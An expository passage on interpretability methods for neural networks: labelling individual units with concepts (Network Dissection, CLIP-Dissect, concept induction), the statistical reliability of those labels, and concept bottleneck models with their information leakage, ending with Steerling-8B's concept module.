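On images not used to learn the weights or choose the best single unit, combinations were better on average at outlining concepts and at telling whether an image contained them. This advantage appeared as early as the first layer. Even for colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single units. In AlexNet's fifth layer, outlining performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the same layer, performance at detecting a concept anywhere in the image stopped improving at about 50 units for most categories, though scenes needed only about 15. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of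 Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the figure of 16 units for one of its baselines.

This result is compatible with the rotation experiment, because single units can match concepts better than random directions do but worse than directions chosen to match them. But the learned weights are a linear probe, so they don't show that the network itself combines the units in that way.

Fong and Vedaldi also argue that a good explanation of a unit should account for the whole range of its activations, not just the few images that activate it most, which tend to be the easy cases. For example, a unit may respond to wheels in its top ten images and to many kinds of round objects in the next thousand.

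### Several concepts in one unit

Many units help to represent more than one concept. Bau and colleagues show one unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Network Dissection keeps only the best-scoring label for each unit, so a reader who sees the first unit labelled "horse" wouldn't know that it also responds to dogs.

Mu and Andreas addressed this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), which extends Network Dissection by joining its concepts into logical labels. Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, of which 400 lie on dogs, 300 on horses and 300 elsewhere, and that dogs cover 2,000 pixels and horses 1,000. The scores are then:

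| Label | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 400 | 2,600 | 0.15 |
| horse | 300 | 1,700 | 0.18 |
| dog or horse | 700 | 3,300 | 0.21 |

The combined label fits best and describes the unit more faithfully. However, allowing longer labels can never lower the best score on the same images, because the search still includes the short ones. Some of the improvement may come from fitting chance patterns in the probe dataset, so a long label should also be scored on new images.

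Whether a unit matches one concept or several can depend on the vocabulary. A unit labelled "dog or horse" might respond to four-legged animals, and the one that responds to the ellipsoids and jets may respond to white, elongated shapes. Other units have no short description that fits. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method, FALCON, found only about 20% of units explainable by its criteria, and that many of the rest responded to several distinct concepts. FALCON therefore used groups of units, which required searching through many possible groups.

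### Labels without labelled pixels

Outlining concepts by hand is slow, and it limits the vocabulary to the outlined concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs only unlabelled images and a list of words. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text describes the image.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a method that runs images through both the network and CLIP, measures how well each word's CLIP scores match each unit's activations, and labels each unit with the best-matching word. They tried it with a list of 20,000 English words.

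Matching on the most active images alone would favour words that apply to almost everything. One of the method's similarity measures, called WPMI, corrects for this by averaging

log c(x) − λ log(mean of c)

over the images x that activate the unit, where c(x) is the estimated probability that x shows the concept and λ sets the penalty for common concepts. Suppose c is 0.9 for "dog" and 1.0 for "animal" in every image that activates the unit, while the means over all images are 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = 1, "dog" scores 1.50 and "animal" 0.22, so the narrower word wins.

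The method doesn't use where in the image a unit activates, so it can't distinguish a response to the dog from a response to the lead. Its vocabulary also includes words that are hard to picture. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, it labelled some units "fostering" and "bibliographic", whereas Network Dissection mostly used labels for concrete things. But it sometimes found a plausible concept that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding".

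### When the best match is a poor one

Yan and colleagues point out that nearly all these methods solve the same problem. If f is the unit, C the list of concepts and D the probe dataset, the label is

ĉ = the concept c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D),

where sim is some measure of similarity. They compare this with machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that matches a human concept, while labelling looks for a human concept that matches a unit of the network.

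A label can look excellent or worthless depending on the similarity measure. Suppose each image either activates the unit or doesn't, and either shows the concept or doesn't. Accuracy is the share of images on which activation and concept agree. Recall is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit, and precision is the share of activating images that show the concept. The first four rows of this table give the two cases that Yan and colleagues simulated, and the other rows follow from them.

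| | Regular concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Unit inactive, concept absent | 0.93 | 0.9499 |
| Unit inactive, concept present | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Unit active, concept absent | 0.02 | 0.0491 |
| Unit active, concept present | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 60% | 1.8% |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.018 |

The rare concept would appear in 10 of 10,000 images. The unit would respond to 9 of those and to 491 images without the concept, so the label would be wrong for 98% of the images that activate the unit. Accuracy would still be 95%, almost entirely because of images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. High recall doesn't show that the label is right either, since a unit that responded to every image would have 100% recall.

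### How far a finite probe dataset can mislead

A similarity measured on a sample can differ from the true value, and a search over many concepts is likely to find one that benefits from luck. Yan and colleagues limit this error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured similarity lies within r of its true value, and the true similarity of the chosen concept is at most 2r below that of the best concept in the list. For the measures in the table,

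r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2m),

where |C| is the number of concepts and m is the number of images that count towards the measure. For accuracy, m includes every image. For recall it includes only images with the concept, for precision only images that activate the unit, and for IoU images that do either.

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023 for accuracy, so the chosen concept's accuracy is at most 4.6 percentage points below the best. Increasing the list to 20,000 words only raises r to 0.026. But for the rare concept, r is 0.10 for IoU and 0.73 for recall, which depends on 10 images, so the bound for recall is too wide to be useful.

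In simulations with 1,000 random datasets, accuracy settled fastest in both cases, but the value it settled on is little help in judging the label. For the rare concept, recall and AUROC were much less reliable than precision and IoU. AUROC measures how often an image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than one without it.

The guarantee also compares the chosen concept only with others in the list. If the list contains no suitable word, the method can come close to the best available score and still produce a wrong label. The guarantee also assumes that the images are independent draws from the inputs of interest. Pixels in one photograph aren't independent, so an analyst using Network Dissection can't count each pixel as a separate example.

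### Would a different sample give a different label?

Yan and colleagues measure stability with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They draw images from the probe dataset with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They label the unit again on the new dataset, repeat this 100 times and count the labels. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the label were "dog" in 70 runs, "fur" in 20, "cat" in 6 and "grass" in 4, the set would be dog, fur and cat.

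They compared the two labelling methods on three image classifiers, using Broden's images and concepts for both.

| Classifier | Runs won by the top label, Network Dissection | Runs won by the top label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels covering 90% of runs, Network Dissection | Labels covering 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
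| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

For ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's top label was replaced by another in about one bootstrap run in three, which is a good reason to publish each unit's label with its frequency. On ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection was far less stable than CLIP-Dissect, so its use of each concept's location, which Yan and colleagues suggest makes it steadier, can't fully explain the differences in stability between the two methods. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 bootstrap runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the images have to pass through the networks only once.

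The paper also guarantees that the set contains the right concept, but this guarantee is harder to rely on. It holds only if the right concept is in the list and beats every other by a known margin, and in practice nobody knows that margin. The formula in the theorem also differs from the one in its proof. If a single run picks the wrong label 1% of the time and the set covers 95 of 100 runs, the theorem's formula gives a probability of 99.7%, while the proof's gives almost zero, so the proof seems to contain a slip. More fundamentally, both formulas treat the runs as independent experiments, but all the runs reuse the same images. If the original sample happens to favour the wrong concept, most of the runs will too.

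Resampling can't correct a biased probe dataset either. If every photograph of a cardboard box in the dataset also has a cat in it, all 100 runs may label a box unit "cat". Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concept vectors changed with the dataset, so we might expect the same of unit labels.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) looks at how researchers judge a unit's label. In its example, a unit that responds to pets is tested on a probe dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

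| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right label. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names precision and recall the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

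They turned this example into two tests for similarity measures. The missing labels test removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and checks whether the score falls. If a unit responds to exactly the 100 images that show a pet, removing 50 labels leaves its recall at 1, so recall fails the test. IoU passes because it drops from 1 to 0.5. The extra labels test checks whether a measure favours concepts that are too broad.

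Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a measure is reliable. Accuracy isn't among the five, perhaps because it barely changes when labels for a rare concept are removed. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, removing half its labels can change the accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

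One of the most common checks also fails to catch labels that are too broad. Researchers show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label describes them. This measures only precision, so people would be right to accept "animal" for the pet unit. When Bau and colleagues ran this check, crowdworkers accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's fifth layer, but some of those labels may be far too broad.

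### Making pictures of the label

A more active check is to produce new images from the label and see whether the unit responds. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases its labelling method on this check. The method first selects units whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median, which excludes units without a clear preference. It then crops the most active region from each unit's top 20 images, groups similar crops, and uses CLIP to propose two concepts for each group, so a unit can receive several labels.

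Finally, an image generator draws pictures of each proposed concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. For one unit in ResNet-18, the concepts proposed from the crops included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coats, so the researchers rejected the beard concept.

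On ResNet-50, the new method's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. This comparison favours the new method because labels with below-average activation rates were discarded before its average was calculated. Without that step, its rate was 73%, which cuts its lead over CLIP-Dissect by about half. Discarding labels may still be useful, since an analyst may prefer fewer labels that have passed a test, but the score used to select the labels can't also be used to prove that the method is better.

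The test also depends on the generator. On a classifier for satellite images, the activation rate fell to 75% for the new method's labels and to 43% for CLIP-Dissect's. The generated pictures looked quite unlike the aerial photographs, so a correct label could fail the test.

Checking a label with generated images measures something close to recall, so "dog" would pass easily for the pet unit even though it is too narrow. Human ratings of the most active images have the opposite weakness, so a label that passes both checks is less likely to be too broad or too narrow.

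### Comparing images that differ in the right way

In the beard and coat example, the generator could expose the wrong label afterwards. Bouanani and colleagues try to avoid such labels. They describe a unit that responds to cartons but could be labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. For each highly activating image, they find the most similar image that activates the unit less than average, such as a cat without a carton.

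Let p and n be the image encoder's lists of numbers for the active and the inactive image, each scaled to length one. The method replaces p with

p − γ(p · n)n,

where γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the shared content it removes. Suppose the first number represents "carton" and the second "cat", with p = (0.6, 0.8) and n = (0, 1). Without the correction, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 0.5, p becomes (0.6, 0.4) and "carton" wins. Too large a γ can also remove part of the right concept if it resembles the unwanted one.

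Bouanani and colleagues check a unit's label by measuring the unit's average activation on generated pictures of the label, how well its activation separates those pictures from random ones, and how strongly its activation on real images correlates with another model's estimate of the concept's presence. They report improvements over earlier methods, including on units of a network that classifies skin lesions. The second check uses the area under the ROC curve, which failed the sanity tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. A unit that responds to all pets but is labelled "dog" could score close to 1, because random pictures contain few pets. The third check deserves more weight because correlation passed those tests.

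### How many units pass a test?

Concept induction searches for a logical description that covers one set of examples and excludes another. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied it to the 64 units of a dense layer in a scene classifier. For each unit, the positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were images that activated it to at most 20%. The researchers linked the objects annotated in each image to a hierarchy of Wikipedia concepts, then used a program to search for the description that sorted the most images correctly.

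To test a unit's label, they collected up to 100 images for it from a search engine. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of the images in a first batch activated the unit, and 32 of the 64 units met this threshold. On a second batch, 29 of these 32 units responded significantly more strongly to images of their own label than to images of other labels. One of the three that failed was a "cars" unit, whose average activation was 1.66 for cars and 1.59 for everything else.

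A significant difference doesn't make a unit specific to its label. Each confirmed unit also responded to between 23% and 78% of the images of other labels. In the first batch, a "fence" unit responded to 99% of fence images and 78% of the others. If one image in 32 showed a fence, only about 4% of the images that activated this unit would show one. The "crosswalk" unit was the most specific, responding to 81% of crosswalk images and 23% of the others, but if crosswalks were equally rare, only about 10% of the images that activated it would show one. Here too, an activation is weak evidence that a rare concept is present, although a strong activation may be better evidence.

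*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) compares this result with four others from the same line of research.

| Task | Units examined | Units validated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, SUN2012 images | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Text | 64 | 23 | 35.9% |
| Scenes, ADE20K images | 64 | 19 | 29.7% |
| Musical instruments | 32 | 9 | 28.1% |
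| Music genres | 32 | 7 | 21.9% |

The shares aren't directly comparable because the tasks, networks and tests differ. For audio, Das and Hitzler turned measurements of three-second clips into tags such as "soft", "bright" or "noisy". A typical label was "noisy and soft". These tags are rough substitutes for what a listener would hear. Das and Hitzler confirmed a label if at least 5 of 10 matching clips activated the unit. This is much easier to pass than a test requiring activation by 80% of a larger set of images. A unit with a true response rate of 30% for such clips would pass about 15% of the time by chance. The second test, on separate clips, eliminated two of the nine confirmed units for genres and one of the ten for instruments.

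Even so, in all five cases more than half of the units had no validated label. Some may respond to concepts missing from the vocabulary, others to several concepts at once, and some may have no role that people could describe. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations. Analysts should therefore be suspicious of any method that confidently labels every unit.

### Does the class need the labelled unit?

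A correct label identifies what a unit responds to, and ablation can then show whether a class depends on that unit. Ji and colleagues switched off a unit in ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mostly for cats and their relatives. They saw a similar pattern in a vision transformer. The label helps explain which classes lost accuracy, as with the snow and mountain units that helped a network recognise ski resorts.

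These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a unit's label predicts the effect of removing it. Ji and colleagues introduced their selection step partly to avoid units that contribute nothing to decisions. But the step only measures how sharply a unit's activation rises for some images, so it doesn't exclude units that respond without affecting the output, like the beak unit with a weight of zero.

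A large ablation effect shows that the class depends on the unit, but the unit's label may still be wrong. Switching off the cat-eye unit would impair recognition of the same classes even if the unit responded to the fur around the eyes. To test both the label and the unit's role, an analyst could retouch the eyes in a photograph without changing the fur. If the cat logit fell, the analyst could run the retouched photograph again while holding the unit at its original activation. If the logit then recovered, that would be good evidence that the eyes affect the class through that unit.

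## Can training make a unit stand for a chosen concept?

When analysts search a trained network for units that match concepts, they may be left without a validated label for most units. Designers can instead choose the concepts first and train a separate unit to score each one. Analysts then know which unit to read, but its score may still reflect information other than the named concept.

### One unit per concept

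The standard design is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named attributes first and then predicts the answer from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They take an ordinary classifier, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and train on examples labelled with both concepts and class. If g is the part of the network up to that layer and f is the part after it, the prediction for a photograph x is f(g(x)). The function f may be a weighted sum, a small network or a set of logic rules, but it receives only the concept scores.

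The training loss has two parts:

loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

The task loss penalises wrong classes, each concept loss penalises wrong scores for one concept, and λ sets the balance between them. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the model:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concept labels. The classifier f meets predicted scores only when the model is in use.
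- Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both parts at once with the loss above, so g can shift a concept score if that helps f predict the class.

They tried all three on the 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 attributes and 200 species, and on 36,369 data points from a study of knee osteoarthritis. The knee model took an X-ray as input, scored ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and then predicted disease severity on a scale from 0 to 3. The knee errors in this table are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes.

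| Model | Error in knee grade | Error in bird species | Error in knee signs | Error in bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee data. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of that data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. On the bird data, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, while the other two methods fell more than six points short.

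For the comparison in the last row, Poeta and colleagues report 91% for the probe and 97% for the bottleneck on birds. The gap is wider by F1 score, at 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the bottleneck. On the knees, the probe's error was 0.68, against 0.53 for the trained units. If doctors already know which signs matter, training a network on those signs is more reliable than hoping it has learnt them.

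Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple linear case to see when a bottleneck should help. Let d be the number of input features, k the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the amounts of noise in the class and the concepts. With enough training data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary regression, is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

If there are a tenth as many concepts as features, and the concepts have a tenth as much noise as the class, this comes to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Concepts are therefore most useful when there are few of them and people can label them more consistently than the class. The analysis assumes that the concepts contain the information the class depends on.

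### Correcting a concept score

A bottleneck lets an expert correct the model while it is in use. Suppose that

parrot logit = 3 × hooked beak + 2 × green plumage − 4,

and that the model gives a green parrot 0.2 for "hooked beak" and 1 for "green plumage". The logit is −1.4. An ornithologist who can see the beak changes 0.2 to 1, and the logit rises to 1.0.

Koh and colleagues simulated such an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten signs reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They think a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say only careful studies with people could show this.

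Corrections also helped on the birds, though it took several to make a large difference. The simulated expert corrected related attributes together, so one answer set every wing-colour score. The jointly trained bird model passes logits to f instead of probabilities, so there is no obvious number to enter for "yes". For "yes", the researchers entered the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training, and for "no", the 5th. When they gave f probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. These experiments assumed that the expert never makes a mistake.

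A model can predict concepts and classes well and still respond badly to corrections. Independent models gained the most when the expert corrected every concept, because f had learned from true concept labels, which are what an expert supplies. A jointly trained knee model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Replacing the small nonlinear network in f with a weighted sum made corrections less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

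Correcting a concept score shows what the model would do with a different score, which the opening section calls "sensitivity". It doesn't show what would happen if the concept changed in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can improve the predicted arthritis grade, even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis.

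### Reserving an axis or a group of units

Concept whitening, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each concept an axis of an existing layer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes two steps. The method first decorrelates the layer's outputs, so that no two tend to rise or fall together. It then rotates the layer until examples of each chosen concept score as high as possible along that concept's axis. Suppose a layer has two decorrelated outputs and photographs of beaks lie mostly in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The rotation turns this direction into (1, 0), so the first output becomes the beak axis. Both steps happen while the network learns its main task, and axes without a concept can carry other information the task needs.

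Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give each concept a group of units. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain that the network computes two lists of numbers for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The classifier receives the mixture

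p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

If p = 0.9, c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (0, 1), the mixture is (1.8, 1). If an expert confirms that the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the mixture becomes (2, 1). Training sometimes replaces p with the true label so that the model learns to use such corrections.

These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but much of the information they use now lies outside p. The network computes c⁺ separately for each photograph, so the c⁺ for "hooked beak" could be (2, 1) for a parrot and (2, 5) for an albatross. Even if p is 1 for both birds, the classifier can distinguish them by the second number, which a reader would not recognise as describing a beak.

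### Getting concepts without labelling them

Labelling every training example with every concept is expensive. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that newer designs often get the labels from language and vision-language models. A language model can propose the concept words. CLIP can then score how well each image matches each word, as Lee and colleagues describe. Other methods find concepts in the data without supervision, and prototype networks compare the input with stored examples.

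A label-free model is easier to build, but its concepts are only as accurate as CLIP's scores. If CLIP scores "hooked beak" highly for any photograph of a parrot, even when the beak is hidden, a unit trained to match those scores will make the same mistake, and checking the unit against CLIP will not reveal it. Someone still has to compare a sample of the scores with the photographs.

### What a beak score can tell the classifier

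Joint training can lead a concept bottleneck model to encode information about the class in its concept scores. For example, parrots and albatrosses both have hooked beaks, but the network may learn to give parrots a "hooked beak" score of 0.9 and albatrosses 0.6. The classifier can then separate the two species with a threshold at 0.75. A reader would take both scores to mean that the beak is hooked, and perhaps that the model was less sure about the albatross. An explanation that the model recognised the parrot by its hooked beak would be wrong, because the albatross has one too.

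This is leakage, and it also explains how a correct intervention can do harm. Suppose an ornithologist sees that the albatross has a hooked beak and raises the score from 0.6 to 1. The classifier treats anything above 0.75 as a parrot, so this accurate correction changes its answer from albatross to parrot.

Joint training encourages leakage because the class loss rewards any information in the scores that helps predict the class. Parisini and colleagues show this with two artificial concepts and a class that applies when at least one of them is present. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and the class. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the class's than the concept's.

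But leakage can happen even when the concept units never receive information about the class. Mahinpei and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network on the rest to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer was "no" for every image, so the true concept labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict odd or even from the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

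The scores helped because each one reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no" for that concept, and different digits lie at different distances. The "four" score closely tracked an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. Even scores for meaningless concepts, made by cutting the input space at random, carried this kind of information, and carried more as the number of concepts grew.

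Leakage becomes worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were present, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model labels for only two. Those two labels determine the class when both concepts are present or both are absent. When only one is present, the class depends entirely on the missing concept, so the best possible AUROC from the true labels is 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its scores must have carried the missing concept too. Each of its two units predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the concepts were unrelated in the data.

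Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not consistently learn that concept across training runs and sometimes carried information about the other two. Concept whitening didn't prevent leakage either. On a task about small digits, any of three concepts could still be predicted from any of the axes. One reason is that decorrelated outputs can still depend on each other. For example, if one output is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second.

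### Measuring leakage

Suppose parrots, albatrosses and sparrows are equally common, and their "hooked beak" scores are always 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. Identifying the species takes log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of information. The true beak label provides 0.92 bits, because it identifies sparrows but doesn't distinguish parrots from albatrosses. The score provides all 1.58 bits, because it differs for each species, so it leaks the extra 0.67 bits.

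Parisini and colleagues base their concepts-task leakage score on this comparison between the score and the true label. Their interconcept leakage score measures the extra information a concept's score carries about other concepts, for example when a beak score reveals whether the plumage is green. They report that the two scores predict how models respond to corrections better than earlier measures do. Response to corrections is a sensible test, since leakage matters most when somebody relies on a concept score to mean what its name suggests.

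*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a measure of leakage that doesn't require estimating information. It compares two simple classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the class. A higher F1 score with the predicted concepts indicates leakage. But leakage can also occur without a higher score, because a badly trained unit can lose information about its own concept while gaining information about the class, and the two effects can cancel.

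*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by defining leakage as how much the continuous scores reduce uncertainty about the class when the yes-or-no concepts are already known. In the bird example, this is again 0.67 bits. Information that the scores lose about the concept can't offset what they add, because the yes-or-no concepts already supply it.

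### What it costs to stop it

The simplest remedy is to turn every score into "yes" or "no" before the classifier sees it. The albatross's 0.6 and the parrot's 0.9 both become 1, so the difference disappears. Parisini and colleagues combine this with independent training and say that such a model has no leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. A long list of yes-or-no answers can identify a class even if each answer carries only its own concept. Parisini and colleagues' definition excludes this, but an explanation built on such a list can still be misleading.

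*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes another remedy, applied during training. In an ordinary bottleneck, each unit has to predict its concept but can also encode other information. A "minimal" bottleneck also requires the unit's output to be predictable from the concept alone. If a unit scores one hooked beak 0.6 and another 0.9, the difference can't be predicted from the concept "hooked beak", so training pushes the two scores together.

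All these remedies remove information that the classifier was using. If the concepts don't contain everything the class depends on, accuracy has to fall. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts covers. A jointly trained model may encode signs of spread in the "tumour grade" score, where a doctor can't see them or safely correct them. Without leakage, the model would ignore the spread. It is better to add the missing concept and, if a biopsy can't reveal it, to supply a different test result.

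Leakage can also come from a final step that is too simple. Suppose a class applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true labels can express this, so joint training reduces the class error by moving the concept scores away from the true labels until a weighted sum works. A more flexible f would remove this cause of leakage but would be harder to follow.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the final step to the concept scores can seriously reduce performance. One response is to pass the remaining information through a side channel, which is more transparent than hiding it in a beak score. But Koh and colleagues warn that the side channel may also detect beaks, in which case correcting the beak score changes only one of the two routes by which beaks affect the answer.

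Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a warning. If a model predicts the class much better from continuous scores than from yes-or-no concepts, its concept list probably leaves out something important, and an expert may be able to identify it.

### A beak score that does not come from the beak

A unit can predict its concept accurately and carry no other information about the class, but still rely on the wrong part of the image. Knab and colleagues note that an earlier review listed this problem, spatial grounding, among the key challenges for concept-based models.

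The bird labels do little to make a network use the part of the image that shows each attribute. Koh and colleagues, like the researchers who extracted the albatross rules, gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so the species determines all 112 labels. A network could recognise an albatross by its wings and predict a hooked beak, and the prediction would be scored as correct even if a rock hid the beak. High concept accuracy on these data is therefore poor evidence that the "hooked beak" unit responds to beaks. The shared labels may also help explain why joint training, which rewards recognising the species, gave the lowest attribute error.

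Koh and colleagues ran a related experiment with backgrounds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new scene, using one kind of background for each species during training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that several species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against several backgrounds during training.

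However, the bottleneck's attribute error rose from 3.1% on the original photographs to 6.9% on the pasted birds. Pasted birds may simply be harder to recognise, but some of the increase could come from attribute units that had learned to use the background. A direct test would cover the beak in a photograph and check that the "hooked beak" score falls, then cover the tail instead and check that it doesn't.

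### A concept module inside a language model

Steerling-8B is Guide Labs' attempt to build concepts into a language model with eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model. All the results below are Guide Labs' own measurements.

To build a list of concepts, the team first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one. Clustering, filtering and merging reduced about 14 million different tags to roughly 33,000 concepts, from broad themes to narrow technical topics. The team then trained a smaller model to label passages with these concepts and used it to annotate the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

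Madsen and colleagues checked whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words most typical of its passages and judged whether those words formed a recognisable idea. Annotators found a recognisable idea in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27% and no clear idea in 17%. In a second set of ratings, covering 34 concepts, the library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. The names were rated well, but many concepts may still be hard to recognise from their typical words.

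### How the module splits a logit

A language model assigns a logit to each possible token, which is a word or part of a word. Steerling's concept module sits just before this last step and splits the activations h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual.

The known part is a sum of learned vectors, one for each named concept, each multiplied by that concept's score. The unknown part does the same for about three times as many concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual is whatever remains. Because the last step is a weighted sum, each token's logit splits into the same three parts. For example, if the known part contributes 0.5, the unknown part 6.5 and the residual 1.0, the logit is 8.0.

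The three parts would add up exactly for any network and any list of concept vectors, because the residual is defined as the remainder. The exact split is therefore no evidence that the named concepts matter. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the residual could account for everything, so they train the model to keep it small.

Steerling's training also includes two measures intended to limit leakage. The model often receives the true concept labels in place of its own scores, which reduces the opportunity for the scores to carry extra information. Another loss term penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts but, like concept whitening, misses nonlinear dependence. The unknown part resembles the spare unit that failed to prevent leakage in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, though Steerling has these extra safeguards.

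The labels apply to whole passages, so the model has to infer which tokens express a concept. It combines the token scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

### What the measurements show

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and used the results to forecast four measures for Steerling-8B. One forecast used only total computing power, while the other treated model size and the amount of text separately.

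| Measure | Forecast from computing power | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the logit from known and unknown concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and its favoured tokens, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

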